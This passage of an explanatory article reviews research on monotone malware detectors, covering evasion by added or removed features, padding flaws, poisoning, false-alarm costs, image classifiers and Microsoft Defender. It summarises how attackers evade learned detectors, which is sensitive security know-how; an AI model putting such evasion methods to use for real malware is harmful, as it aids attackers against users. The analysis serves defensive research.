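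Gimenez and colleagues also tried to repair EMBER's features with the learned first layer described earlier. Adding this layer in front of a monotone network raised the share of files still detected under all the attacks from 71.5% to 96.0%. With the layer in front of an ordinary network, the share was 91.0%. The layer hadn't learned to handle all of the attacks, since 4% of files still evaded the monotone version.

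### The padding flaw in MalConv

A feature can also fall for reasons its designers never considered. Fleshman and colleagues expected no file to evade their restricted version of MalConv when they repeated their attack with an appended section, but 0.6% did.

The cause was the way MalConv handles files of different lengths. It pads each file to 2.1 million positions with the value 256, which lies outside the normal range of bytes. The padding is supposed to mean nothing, but malicious files in the training data were probably shorter on average than benign ones and so had more of it, and the network learned to treat it as a slight sign of malice. When the attacker added a section to a file, the section replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence that the network was using.

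All the files that evaded the detector were small, and the added section made up half of each altered file. The detector had counted padding as slightly suspicious, which was just enough to flag the original files. Fleshman and colleagues checked this explanation by filling the new section with random bytes. The same files still evaded detection, so the section's content didn't matter. They propose setting the numbers that represent the padding value to zero during training, so that padding can't affect the score.

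The flaw appeared in only six files, but it matters because the restricted weights had seemed to rule it out. Fleshman and colleagues found it by altering whole files and running them through the complete detector. They would have missed it if they had only switched features from absent to present.

### Removal and substitution

Even a correctly built monotone detector gives no guarantee once the attacker can lower a feature's value. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019). They trained monotone boosted trees to recognise malicious PDF files from the paths through each document's structure. For each kind of change, they then calculated the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which they could prove that no such change would make the detector call the file benign.

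The share was about 99% when the attacker could insert content anywhere in the document. It fell to between 5.7% and 8.8%, depending on the number of trees, when the attacker could instead delete content from one main branch of the document, and to zero when the attacker could delete from two.

An ordinary neural network showed the opposite pattern. It had no provable protection against insertions, but 90% of files were provably protected against deletions from one branch and 50% against deletions from two. This is probably because an ordinary detector can treat missing benign content as suspicious, so a malicious file may still look like malware after losing some of its content. A monotone detector must give its lowest score to a file with no features, and deleting content can only move a file toward that score.

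These figures exaggerate the danger, because many of the deletions would destroy the malware. One attack with full knowledge of the monotone detectors evaded them for every test file by changing at most 15 features in the file's description. When Chen and colleagues turned the altered descriptions back into PDF files, none was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the harmful part.

Another attack moved the harmful part within the document, deleted other content, and used a sandbox to check that each file still behaved maliciously. It evaded a monotone detector with a hundred trees for every file in the test, with at most ten feature changes. Removal was therefore a practical threat to this detector unless it was done blindly.

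A defender can extend the guarantee to some removals by including them in training. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to withstand both insertions and deletions, and could then prove that 99% of the malicious files would stay flagged after any deletion from one branch, and 59% after deletions from two. Protection against unlimited insertions was 89%, weaker than in the monotone detectors.

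The guarantee also doesn't cover substitution. If an attacker replaces one function in a program with an equivalent one, the program's description may change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Neither description is at least as large as the other in every feature, so monotonicity places no limit on how their scores compare. Suppose the toy detector's feature A, which has a weight of 2, has an equivalent that was rare in the training data and received a weight of only 0.3. Replacing A with it lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.8, and the file passes.

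Gimenez and colleagues' framework shows that preventing this requires features that are identical for any two programs, *P* and *P′*, that the attacker can turn into each other. This is because a monotone feature mapping must satisfy both φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) and φ(P′) ≤ φ(P). Defenders can make the features identical for the substitutes they know about by merging equivalent functions into a single feature, as Incer and colleagues did with static and dynamic imports.

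Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper proposes other constraints for features that an attacker can set to almost any value. One, called stability, limits how far the score can move when a single such feature changes. Another requires that if the detector is highly confident that an input is malicious, no change to the easily altered features can reverse the verdict. Unlike monotonicity, these constraints let a feature count as evidence for or against malice, but they limit the damage if an attacker fakes it. Chen and colleagues trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts that provably satisfied five properties at once.

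### Poisoned data, missed malware and false alarms

The inequality f(x) ≤ f(x′) compares two files under the same trained model, so it offers no protection if someone corrupts the model's training data. Incer and colleagues exclude such poisoning from their threat model. Suppose an attacker adds many files to the training data that contain feature A and are labeled "benign". Training might then reduce A's weight in the toy detector from 2 to 0.4. The original malicious file now scores 1.9 and passes unaltered, although the detector is still monotone. Herzog and colleagues warn that adding malicious features to benign samples could help an attacker poison MalSets in this way.

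Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect without any attack. If a defender updates the weights every month, February's model may miss a file that January's model flagged. Each model is monotone, but the guarantee applies only within a single model.

The guarantee also covers only malware that the detector flags in its original form. The monotone detector of Incer and colleagues found about 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, so the rest escaped detection without any changes. Likewise, the evasion rate of 0% in Herzog and colleagues' comparison is a share of the malware that each detector had already found, so a monotone detector can have that rate and still miss most malware.

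Malicious content placed inside a benign document is a less obvious case. Chen and colleagues inserted the suspicious parts of known malicious PDF files into a benign one, producing 250 files that still behaved maliciously. Their monotone detector with 100 trees flagged 48.8% of these, while an ordinary neural network flagged none. The benign content couldn't lower the monotone detector's score, but the new files lacked some of the original malware's structure and so probably contained less evidence of malice. The guarantee would apply only if the detector flagged the transplanted parts on their own.

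Finally, a monotone detector does not stop someone from making a benign file look malicious, and may make it easier. Take a benign program with three harmless features. If someone adds feature A, the original toy detector gives the program a score of 2 − 3 = −1 and lets it pass. The monotone version does not count the harmless features, so it gives the program a score of 2 and raises a false alarm. Incer and colleagues accept this risk because they see less incentive for such an attack than for evasion. An attacker who wanted to cause false alarms would also need to alter the benign program before the detector scanned it, which is harder than altering their own malware.

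## What it costs to ignore evidence of harmlessness

Attackers can fake harmless features, but these features also help a detector recognize legitimate programs. Suppose a legitimate backup tool has three harmless features, along with features A and B because it opens and rewrites thousands of files much as ransomware does. The ordinary toy detector gives it a score of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, below the threshold of 2. The restricted version gives the harmless features no weight, so the tool scores 3.5 and sets off a false alarm.

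The defender could raise the threshold to 4 to let the tool through, but a malicious file with only A and B also scores 3.5, so it would pass. The defender has to accept the false alarm or miss the malware.

More complicated monotone detectors have the same problem. If a benign file *b* has every feature of a malicious file *m*, then x(m) ≤ x(b) and therefore f(m) ≤ f(b), so any threshold low enough to flag *m* will also flag *b*. Herzog and colleagues report that in their Android data this problem arises for 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14% when it uses 100,000, and 3% when it uses every string in the app's description. They explain the count only briefly, but it seems to cover malicious apps whose features all occur together in some benign app. A longer list of features is more likely to include one that the malware has and the benign app lacks.

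A monotone detector can still use evidence of harmlessness that attackers can't fake. For example, Incer and colleagues' reversed signature feature is 1 if a program lacks a trusted company's signature. If the toy detector adds 1 for a missing signature, the unsigned malware scores 4.5 and a signed backup tool scores 3.5, so a threshold of 4 separates them. An unsigned backup tool still gets the same score as the malware.

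### Early measurements

Incer and colleagues measured the loss on Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They picked five dates, trained detectors on 500,000 scans from before each date, and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector found 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and an ordinary one found 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap in detection ranged from 8 percentage points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014.

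The constraint accounts for only part of the difference of about 13 points, which they call "the cost of security". The monotone detector used only half of the features, the ones they considered safe, while the ordinary detector used every feature. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the missing features.

Failing to retrain could worsen detection even more. The ordinary detector trained just before June 2014 found 77% of that month's malware, while the one trained before March 2013 found only 47% and raised four times as many false alarms.

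Fleshman and colleagues trained their restricted and unrestricted detectors on the same files. The restriction lowered each detector's accuracy by four to five points. The last two columns of the table follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Detector | Accuracy | Missed malware per 1,000 malicious files | False alarms per 1,000 malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 28 | 93 |
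| MalConv, restricted | 89.4% | 112 | 90 |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 13 | 79 |
| Byte sequences, restricted | 91.1% | 115 | 82 |

Almost all of the loss was in recall, or the detection rate. Fleshman and colleagues explain that some malware contains too little evidence of malice to reach the threshold on that evidence alone. They consider this acceptable because security vendors generally prefer missing some malware to raising false alarms. However, the restricted detectors missed four to nine times as much malware as before and raised about as many false alarms, so a vendor would not get the reduction in false alarms that is supposed to justify missing more malware.

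A different threshold would trade one kind of error for the other, but it couldn't recover the whole loss. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The constraint lowered it from 98.1% to 95.3% for MalConv and from 99.6% to 95.5% for the byte-sequence detector.

The spam filters in the same study lost more accuracy, falling from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 emails and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 emails. False alarms on the 2006 emails roughly tripled, from 27 to 79 per 1,000 spam messages.

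Accuracy fell much less in Kouzemtchenko's test on Drebin's Android data. His network without negative weights missed 6.29% of malware, the same as the ordinary network, but its false positive rate was 0.75% instead of 0.21%. He describes this as no significant loss of accuracy, but on the dataset's 123,453 benign apps those rates would mean about 930 false alarms instead of 260.

His softened constraints didn't reduce this drawback. One of them, a penalty on the squares of negative weights, gave no meaningful protection either, probably because the square of a small weight is tiny. For example, a weight of −0.01 adds a penalty of only 0.0001.

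These results date from 2018. The unrestricted baseline that Joyce and colleagues released in 2025 has an AUC of 99.5% on newer files, so the absolute figures from 2018 are a poor guide to what a monotone detector could achieve with current data.

### The constraint and the missing features

Gimenez and colleagues trained ordinary and monotone detectors on the same two sets of features, which allows the comparison that Incer and colleagues lacked. The table gives each detector's AUC on malware families absent from the training data.

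| Detector | EMBER features | 40 hand-picked features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 69.0% |

The boosted trees lose 4.8 points when the constraint is added and 5.2 when they switch to the hand-picked features. With both changes they lose 21.3 points, about twice the sum of the separate losses. The networks show the same pattern. A monotone detector with thousands of features can probably use other signs of malice in place of the benign evidence it has to ignore, but one with only 40 features may have few other signs left to use.

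This makes it difficult to choose features, because fragile features undermine the guarantee, but the constraint lowers detection performance much more if a defender removes too many of them. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no vendor would use, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Raising the alarm if either detector does

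The defender doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of detector. Incer and colleagues also ran them side by side and flagged a file if either one did:

f(x) = f(ordinary)(x) or f(monotone)(x).

In the toy example, the defender could set the restricted detector's threshold at 4 and leave the ordinary one's at 2. The backup tool then passes both. Only the ordinary detector catches the malicious file with A and B, and the file's author can evade it by adding two harmless features. A malicious file with a third incriminating feature worth 1 would score 4.5 on the restricted detector, and adding features could not get it through.

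The two detectors' false alarms add up, except where both flag the same benign file, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. Incer and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, and three appear below.

| Monotone detector's detection rate | Ordinary detector's detection rate | Combined detection rate | Combined false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% | 71.9% | 72.2% | 0.98% |
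| 55.9% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 1.10% |
| 62.0% | 58.8% | 70.2% | 1.10% |

The first column is the share of malware that the combined detector still catches when attackers only add content. In the second row, that share is 56%. The ordinary detector catches another 17%, but attackers can hide that malware by adding content. From the first row to the third, the share in the first column rises by 25 points, while overall detection falls by only two.

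Across all five test dates, a combination with a false positive rate of about 1% found 75% of malware on average, as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone half of the combination found 56%, while the monotone detector found 62% when used alone with a looser threshold. The combination therefore has no noticeable loss in detection when nobody is trying to evade it, but when everyone is, it finds about six percentage points less malware than the monotone detector would alone.

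Fleshman and colleagues suggest switching between two detectors instead of running both. The unrestricted one would handle normal operation, and the restricted one would take over when an attack seemed to be under way. A large drop in the restricted detector's confidence, which they observed in their experiments, might be a sign of attack. They didn't test the switch, and an attacker who knew about it could try to avoid triggering it.

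### Learning features that substitution can't lower

Another way to limit the loss in performance is to repair fragile features instead of discarding them. Gimenez and colleagues do this with ERDALT, the network whose first layer learns to merge features that an attacker can swap for each other. It learns from 1,033 examples of altered malware.

For each example, let δ be the change in the file's features. Each output of the first layer, *L*, is a sum of the features multiplied by learned weights, and training penalises the layer whenever an output of L(δ) is negative. In the earlier CreateFile example, δ is (−1, +1), so an output with weights (1, 0) falls by 1 and is penalised, while one with weights (1, 1) doesn't change.

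Because the layer only multiplies and adds, the effects of several changes in a row also add up:

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ).

If no term is negative, no sequence of these changes can lower any output. The rest of the network is monotone, so the score can't fall either.

This proof assumes that training covers every possible δ and removes every negative output. That is feasible only if a given change has the same effect on every program. Replacing a function call does, but the effect of adding bytes depends on the file's size. A thousand extra bytes can halve a byte value's proportion in a file of a thousand bytes and make almost no difference in a file of a million. For the proportions in EMBER, ERDALT therefore has to generalise from examples, without a guarantee.

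The learned layer still more than made up for the AUC lost to the monotone constraint. The constraint alone had lowered the network's AUC on EMBER's features from 91.6% to 87.4%. Adding the layer raised it to 93.0%, and the network then withstood all the test attacks on 96% of files. An ordinary network with the same layer had an AUC of 94.3%, so the constraint now lowered AUC by only 1.3 points.

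Gimenez and colleagues did better on both measures with a simpler method, though, which kept only the features that none of the 1,033 examples had lowered. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an AUC of 95.2% with these features, and none of the attacks evaded it. It isn't monotone, so it has no guarantee against other attacks. Monotone trees using the same selection method also withstood every attack but had an AUC of only 86.7%.

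### Protecting against specified edits

A monotone detector resists unlimited additions of every kind. Chen and colleagues reduced the drawbacks of such a detector for PDF files by requiring protection only against edits within a chosen part of the document. They divided the document into its 42 main branches, such as its pages or metadata. One property requires a malicious file to stay flagged after any insertion into a single branch, and another requires the same after any deletion from one.

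Even a single branch allows too many edits to test individually. The one for pages has 1,195 features, each of which can be present or absent, giving 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain the scores of all the variants. Suppose the score is

f = 3a − 0.8c₁ − 0.7c₂,

where *a* is present and the attacker may insert *c₁* and *c₂*. The score then lies between 1.5 and 3. With a threshold of 2, the detector might let a variant through. Training adjusts the weights to raise the bottom of the range above 2, while also reducing errors on unaltered files. In a neural network the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so the method can fail to prove that a file is safe even when it is.

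Limiting the edits matters because a heavily altered malicious file can have nearly the same features as a benign one. A detector trained to flag every such variant will flag benign files too. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to train detectors on evasive malware without suitably limiting the edits. False positive rates rose to 85% for PDF files and 67% for Android apps.

The table shows the cost on their 2,698 benign test files. The numbers of false alarms follow from the published rates.

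| Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 2 |
| Network trained for edits to one branch | 99.74% | 0.56% | 15 |
| Network also trained for unlimited insertions | 99.15% | 1.89% | 51 |
| Monotone trees | 98.9–99.1% | 1.78–1.89% | 48–51 |

The network protected against edits to one branch raised far fewer false alarms than monotone trees did, but still about seven times as many as the ordinary network. The network trained for unlimited insertions raised no fewer than the trees. It had to satisfy the insertion rule only for malicious files, while a monotone detector satisfies it for benign files too, but this looser requirement doesn't seem to have reduced false alarms. The one-branch network appears to raise fewer because its protection is narrower.

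Chen and colleagues summarise that protection as an average "verified robust accuracy" of 92.27%, the mean over three kinds of edit. They prove that 99.7% of malicious files stay flagged after deletions from one branch, 91.9% after insertions into one, and 85.3% after deletions from two. They can't prove this for any of the files after insertions into all or almost all of the branches.

The training still made other attacks harder. An attack that could insert, delete and replace content anywhere eventually got every test file past the one-branch network, but it had to change up to 475 features to do so, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Training time also rose from less than a minute to 84 minutes.

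### Keeping the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by changing what the detector can read and how it combines the evidence. Their detector MalSets processes an Android app in four steps:

1. A general-purpose language tool converts each feature string, such as the name of a permission, into 3,072 numbers that represent its text.
2. A small neural network turns these into 200 channel values for that string, none of them negative.
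3. For each channel, the detector keeps the largest value that any string in the app produced.
4. It multiplies the 200 results by weights that can't be negative and adds them up to get the score.

The conversion in the first step lets the detector use strings that were not in its training data. This is useful on Android, where new names appear all the time. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings had not appeared in the training year, and a detector with a fixed vocabulary cannot use any of them.

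Taking the largest value in the third step stops weak evidence from adding up. If a large benign app has 200 strings that each contribute 0.05 to a channel, a sum would give 10, more than the 3 that another app gets from a single highly suspicious string. The maximum gives 0.05 for the benign app and 3 for the suspicious one. This matters for a monotone detector because it can't use harmless features to offset false evidence, as an ordinary detector could.

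Herzog and colleagues compared the detectors on the same apps as in their attack experiments, about one in ten of which was malicious. They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that finds 40% of malware and whose alarms are correct 40% of the time has an F1 score of 40 out of 100. The table compares each type of detector with and without the constraint.

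| Type of detector | F1 without the constraint | F1 with the constraint | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

No additive attack evaded the constrained versions, and MalSets was clearly the most accurate of them. It scored 38.4, which is slightly higher than the ordinary DeepDrebin, level with ordinary boosted trees, and lower than the best existing unrestricted detector, which scored 43.6.

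The constraint still lowers F1 substantially. MalSets loses 9.7 points, more than the weighted sum's 6.9, but its proportional loss is the smallest because its unrestricted version scored much higher.

It's less clear which part of the design explains MalSets' advantage. Replacing the maximum with a sum lowers the F1 only from 38.4 to 36.3, so adding up evidence can't explain most of DeepDrebin's drop to 13.1. Reading every string isn't essential either. A version without the language tool, limited to a fixed list of 100,000 features, scored 40.5, although its confidence was a less reliable guide to its errors. Some of the advantage comes from training. When Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets with DeepDrebin's settings, its F1 in the validation months fell from 76.9 to 65.8. MalSets probably also benefits from negative weights, which it can use while interpreting each string but the constrained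 DeepDrebin can't use anywhere.

### Accuracy under attack and the price of false alarms

Fleshman and colleagues argue that accuracy on unaltered files is the wrong standard for a security product, because attackers will alter their files. In their experiments, the unrestricted detectors failed almost completely under attack. Avoiding that seems worth losing about five points of accuracy.

The argument works for malware but not for benign files, whose developers aren't trying to evade anything. Benign files are also far more common. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 PDF files are malicious and every detector finds all 100. At the rates measured by Chen and colleagues, the ordinary network would raise about 70 false alarms, the network protected against one-branch edits about 560, and the monotone trees about 1,800. With the trees, only one alarm in 19 would be correct. Users and analysts would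 have to deal with those false alarms every day, even when no one was attacking.

When false positive rates are equal, the choice depends on how much malware uses additions to evade detection. Let *p* be that share, and assume that the additions always fool an ordinary detector. With the average detection rates of Incer and colleagues, the expected results are:

- ordinary detector: 74.6% × (1 − p)
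- monotone detector: 61.9%
- combined detector: 75.2% − 19.2% × p

The monotone detector beats the ordinary one once *p* exceeds about 17%. The combined detector does at least as well as the ordinary one at every value of *p*, and beats the monotone one until *p* reaches about 69%. The exact figures apply only to those detectors and data, but a combination is probably the better choice whenever a defender expects both evasive and ordinary malware.

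This calculation treats the ordinary detector as fixed, but a vendor would retrain it on the evasive files. Herzog and colleagues tested this by altering every malicious app with full knowledge of the detector. Without altered apps in its training data, the unrestricted version of MalSets fell from an F1 of 48.1 to 2.3. When analysts could label some of the altered apps each month and add them to the training data, its F1 recovered to 36.7, slightly below MalSets's 38.4. Its F1 was 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being selected for labelling.

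Retraining can therefore recover much of the protection that the constraint provides, but only after analysts find the evasive files. Until then, the malware gets through. The share *p* can also change. If a popular detector is easy to evade by adding content, more malware authors have a reason to do so, and a low *p* measured beforehand would understate how much protection the detector needs.

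## The same restriction applied to image classifiers

The guarantee for monotone malware detectors depends on having only two classes and attackers who want only one kind of error. An image classifier may have hundreds of classes, and an attacker may want to make an image from any class pass for any other. Banning negative weights doesn't stop additive attacks here, because evidence for one class counts against all the others.

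### How adding "potato" hides a cat

An image classifier usually computes a raw score *vᵢ* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / Σ e^(vⱼ), summing over all classes j.

Suppose a photo scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "potato", and ignore the other classes. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 95%. If an attacker raises the potato score to 10 and leaves the cat score alone, the probability of "cat" falls below 1%. As Fleshman and colleagues put it, the attacker only needs to add "potato" to the photo, without removing any "cat".

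A malware detector would have the same weakness if it used softmax with one output for "malicious" and another for "benign". In the toy example, features A and B would give the malicious output a score of 3.5, and each harmless feature would add 1 to the benign output. None of these weights is negative, but softmax with two classes depends only on the difference between the scores, so each harmless feature still lowers the probability of malware. Kouzemtchenko avoids this by giving his restricted network a single output.

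### Why softmax undoes the restriction

Researchers first banned negative weights in image networks to make them easier to understand, not to protect them from attack. *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints* (Chorowski and Zurada, 2015) tested the idea on handwritten digits and news articles. Without negative weights, a network's units can only add their inputs, and they tend to respond to recognisable parts of an image, such as a stroke of a digit.

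*Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (Ayinde and Zurada, 2018) penalised negative weights instead of banning them, and reported only a very small loss of accuracy. It also found that an earlier penalty on the squares of negative weights left many small negative weights in place. This fits Kouzemtchenko's finding that such a penalty gave his malware detector no meaningful protection.

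According to Fleshman and colleagues, Chorowski and Zurada also proved that a non-negative network with softmax has an equivalent unrestricted form. There is therefore little reason to expect the restricted network to resist attacks better than the unrestricted one.

The final layer shows why. Let *h* be the list of inputs to that layer and *wᵢ* the weights for class *i*, so that vᵢ = wᵢ · h. Now add the same list of numbers *c* to every class's weights:

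(wᵢ + c) · h = vᵢ + c · h.

Every score changes by the same amount, c · h, which cancels out in softmax. If the numbers in *c* are large enough, no weight is negative any more, but the probabilities are exactly what they were. In this example, *c* is (1, 3):

| Class | Original weights | Weights after adding *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, −3 | 3, 0 |
| Potato | −1, 4 | 0, 7 |

The cat score minus the potato score is 3h₁ − 7h₂ with either set of weights. The second input therefore counts against "cat" as strongly as before, even though its weight for "cat" is now zero. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested this property of softmax, together with another way of rewriting the network, on 1,000 random inputs and ten classes. The probabilities never differed by more than rounding error.

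This derivation covers only the final layer. Banning negative weights in the earlier layers too would limit what the network can compute, but raising one class's score would still lower the other classes' probabilities in the softmax.

### A separate yes-or-no output for each class

Fleshman and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as "is this a cat?" and "is this a potato?". Each output is

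σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that class's own score. After training, they divide the outputs by their sum to get probabilities.

In the earlier example, a cat score of 5 gives an output of 0.993. However high the attacker pushes the potato score, the potato output can't exceed 1, so the probability of "potato" can't exceed

1 / (1 + 0.993) ≈ 50.2%.

To make the network 99% sure that the photo shows a potato, the attacker has to lower the cat score from 5 to about −4.6, which brings the cat output down to about 0.01. The non-negative weights are meant to make this harder by preventing potato features from lowering the cat score.

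However, the method at best prevents confident errors. An attacker who only wants the wrong label can still succeed by adding "potato", because 50.2% is more than the 49.8% left for "cat".

The restriction also covered only part of the network. Fleshman and colleagues first trained each network with softmax, then retrained it with the separate outputs and no negative weights in its final fully connected layers. Training a restricted network from scratch often made it less accurate. Because the earlier layers could still use negative weights, a change to the pixels could reduce the cat evidence before it reached the restricted layers. The Android detector DeepDrebin had the same problem when only its last layer was restricted.

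They also did not restrict batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network. They argue that it doesn't break the constraint, because it amounts to rescaling the weights and changing the constants. But that is true only if the scale factors are positive, since a negative one would reverse the sign of a weight.

### Erasing part of a "1"

Fleshman and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a handwritten "1" that an attacker wants the network to read as "0". The attack on an ordinary network brightened pixels roughly where the outline of a zero would be. The attack on the restricted network had to erase part of the "1" instead, and the result no longer looked like a realistic digit.

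This illustration has only two classes, with "1" standing for malware and "0" for benign files, so it is closer to malware detection than to ordinary image classification. The digits are bright strokes on a black background, so a black pixel means that no ink is present, much as a 0 in a malware detector's description of a file means that a feature is absent.

In a photograph, a dark pixel can also be evidence, for example of a black cat. A network whose cat score could only rise with brightness could not use that evidence. Giving the network both the brightness *x* of each pixel and its darkness, 1 − *x*, would fix this, but any change to a pixel would then raise one input and lower the other, so monotonicity would not limit how the score changes. Replacing one function with another in a program also raises one input and lowers another, so the guarantee does not cover that change either.

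### Results on four image collections

Fleshman and colleagues tested their method on four standard image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other three contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. The last column of the table shows the network's level of confidence in the attacker's chosen label at which no attacks succeeded.

| Collection | Classes | Ordinary accuracy | Restricted accuracy | Confidence at which attacks failed |
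|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | At most 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.3% | 91.6% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.2% | 71.7% | At most 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 56.6% | 56.3% | At most 2% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every image dataset, compared with four to five points for the malware detectors. Much of the difference is probably due to the image classifiers' earlier layers, which were unrestricted and could use evidence of any kind. On MNIST, the share of misread digits still rose by more than half, from 0.8% to 1.4%.

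These results are for targeted attacks. Fleshman and colleagues tried every wrong label for each image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and picked one at random on the other two datasets. They used two gradient-based attacks, one that takes a single step and a stronger one that takes repeated steps. On CIFAR-10, neither attack raised the restricted network's confidence in the target label to 30%.

The figures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are lower partly because these datasets have more classes. A network that rated every class equally likely would give each one a probability of 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

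Low-confidence errors became easier to cause. On CIFAR-100, the single-step attack succeeded 93% of the time and the repeated one 99% when the network needed to have very little confidence in the wrong label. Fleshman and colleagues suspect that the attacks push the network towards giving every class a similar probability. For instance, if all ten outputs of a CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.001, each class would get 10%, and a tiny increase in one output would decide the label.

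A defender could use this as a warning sign by rejecting any image that the network classifies with a confidence of 40% or less. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, where the restricted network's average confidence was 93.8%, this rule would have lowered accuracy by only 1.2%. But it would help only against attacks that can't make the network confident in a wrong answer.

Fleshman and colleagues also checked whether the restriction merely hid the gradient from the attacker. They altered images to fool an unrestricted network, then tested those images on the restricted one. Only 1.042% of them fooled it. Kouzemtchenko's distilled malware detector had failed a similar test.

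The image networks that passed this test were still insecure. Fleshman and colleagues state that stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, defeat their method even when the attacker wants a particular label. If any wrong label will do, the method gives no benefit even against the single-step attack. They call the multi-class case a weakness of their approach, though they had expected no benefit there.

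According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), the leading defences for images are now adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images and gives the strongest measured robustness, and randomised smoothing, which combines a network's answers on many altered copies of an image and gives the best guarantees. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust adversarially trained model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, correctly classifies 78.8% of unaltered images and 62.1% under a standard set of attacks.

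### Visible damage as the only limit

Forcing an attacker to remove evidence helps against malware because removal can break the program. Erasing pixels doesn't break an image in this way, since the file still opens as a picture. The attacker only has to avoid damaging the picture so much that its subject is no longer recognizable.

On the three datasets with the smallest images, attacks often changed the classifier's answer by making the picture unrecognisable. Fleshman and colleagues therefore set their own limit and counted an attack as a failure if its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, exceeded 60.

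They chose this number by looking at examples. A truck altered by 10 was still clearly a truck, and at about 60 a vehicle was barely recognisable. By 400 the original object was unrecognisable, and by 1,000 nothing of the image was left.

The evasion rates for those three collections therefore depend on a human judgement about damage, and a looser limit might have let more attacks succeed. The limit was also stricter in one respect than the rule researchers now commonly use. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and the distances above make sense only if each value runs from 0 to 1. A total change of 60 is then an average of about 5/255 per value. The CIFAR-10 benchmark that Bunzel examines allows each value to change by up to 8/255, or about 96 in total, so an attack that changed every value by the full 8/255 would have counted as a failure here.

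An erased "1", like malware that has lost its payload, no longer fits its original label. But an attacker can remove evidence from an image gradually, slightly darkening thousands of pixels and stopping before a person notices, whereas removing a single function call may stop a program from working.

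## One-sided detectors in commercial products and public contests

Incer and colleagues published a monotone malware detector in March 2018, and late that year Microsoft added similar detectors to Defender, its antivirus software. Public contests then let outsiders try to evade learned detectors. The 2019 contest included a version of MalConv without negative weights, and the winning defence in 2020 had a monotone component.

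### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft explained its reasons in a 2019 post, *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad*. Malware authors used to test each new version offline against antivirus products and adjust it until they missed it, so vendors could add a detection only after the attack had begun. Detectors that run in the cloud make this testing harder, because an attacker must either skip it or send the test files to Microsoft, which can watch and react. But attackers also routinely added "clean" features to their malware to mislead detectors, and running them in the cloud doesn't prevent that.

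Microsoft therefore trained logistic regression models in which clean features cannot lower a file's malware score. These models use the same kind of weighted sum that Fleshman and colleagues used to explain the idea. When Defender encounters a new threat, it sends a description of the file to the cloud service, where many detectors score it. By the time of the post, three of these detectors were monotone. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three blocked malware that the other detectors missed.

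Microsoft reported these figures itself in 2019 and doesn't seem to have published newer ones. The 200,000 figure counts devices, not files, so a few widespread files could account for much of it. Microsoft gave no false positive rate for the monotone models. Added clean features may not explain all of these blocks, since any detector that differs from the rest will catch some files they miss. Microsoft also reported that its monotone models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones, as in the research benchmarks.

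For that reason, the monotone models run alongside the ordinary ones. Microsoft combines them in a stacked ensemble, in which another model produces the verdict from the detectors' scores. Incer and colleagues used a simpler rule that flags a file if either detector does. Under that rule, a file that the monotone detector flags stays flagged whatever the attacker adds. A stacked ensemble guarantees this only if a low score from an ordinary detector can never override a high score from a monotone one.

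The toy detectors show why a combining model might learn to do that. The legitimate backup tool has A, B and three harmless features, so it scores 0.5 on the ordinary detector and 3.5 on the monotone one. If most training files with this pair of scores are benign, the combining model will learn to let them through. Malware with A and B gets the same two scores once its author adds three harmless features. Microsoft's figure for unique blocks suggests that a monotone model can sometimes trigger a block by itself, but the company hasn't published the details of how it combines the scores.

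### LockerGoga and trusted signatures

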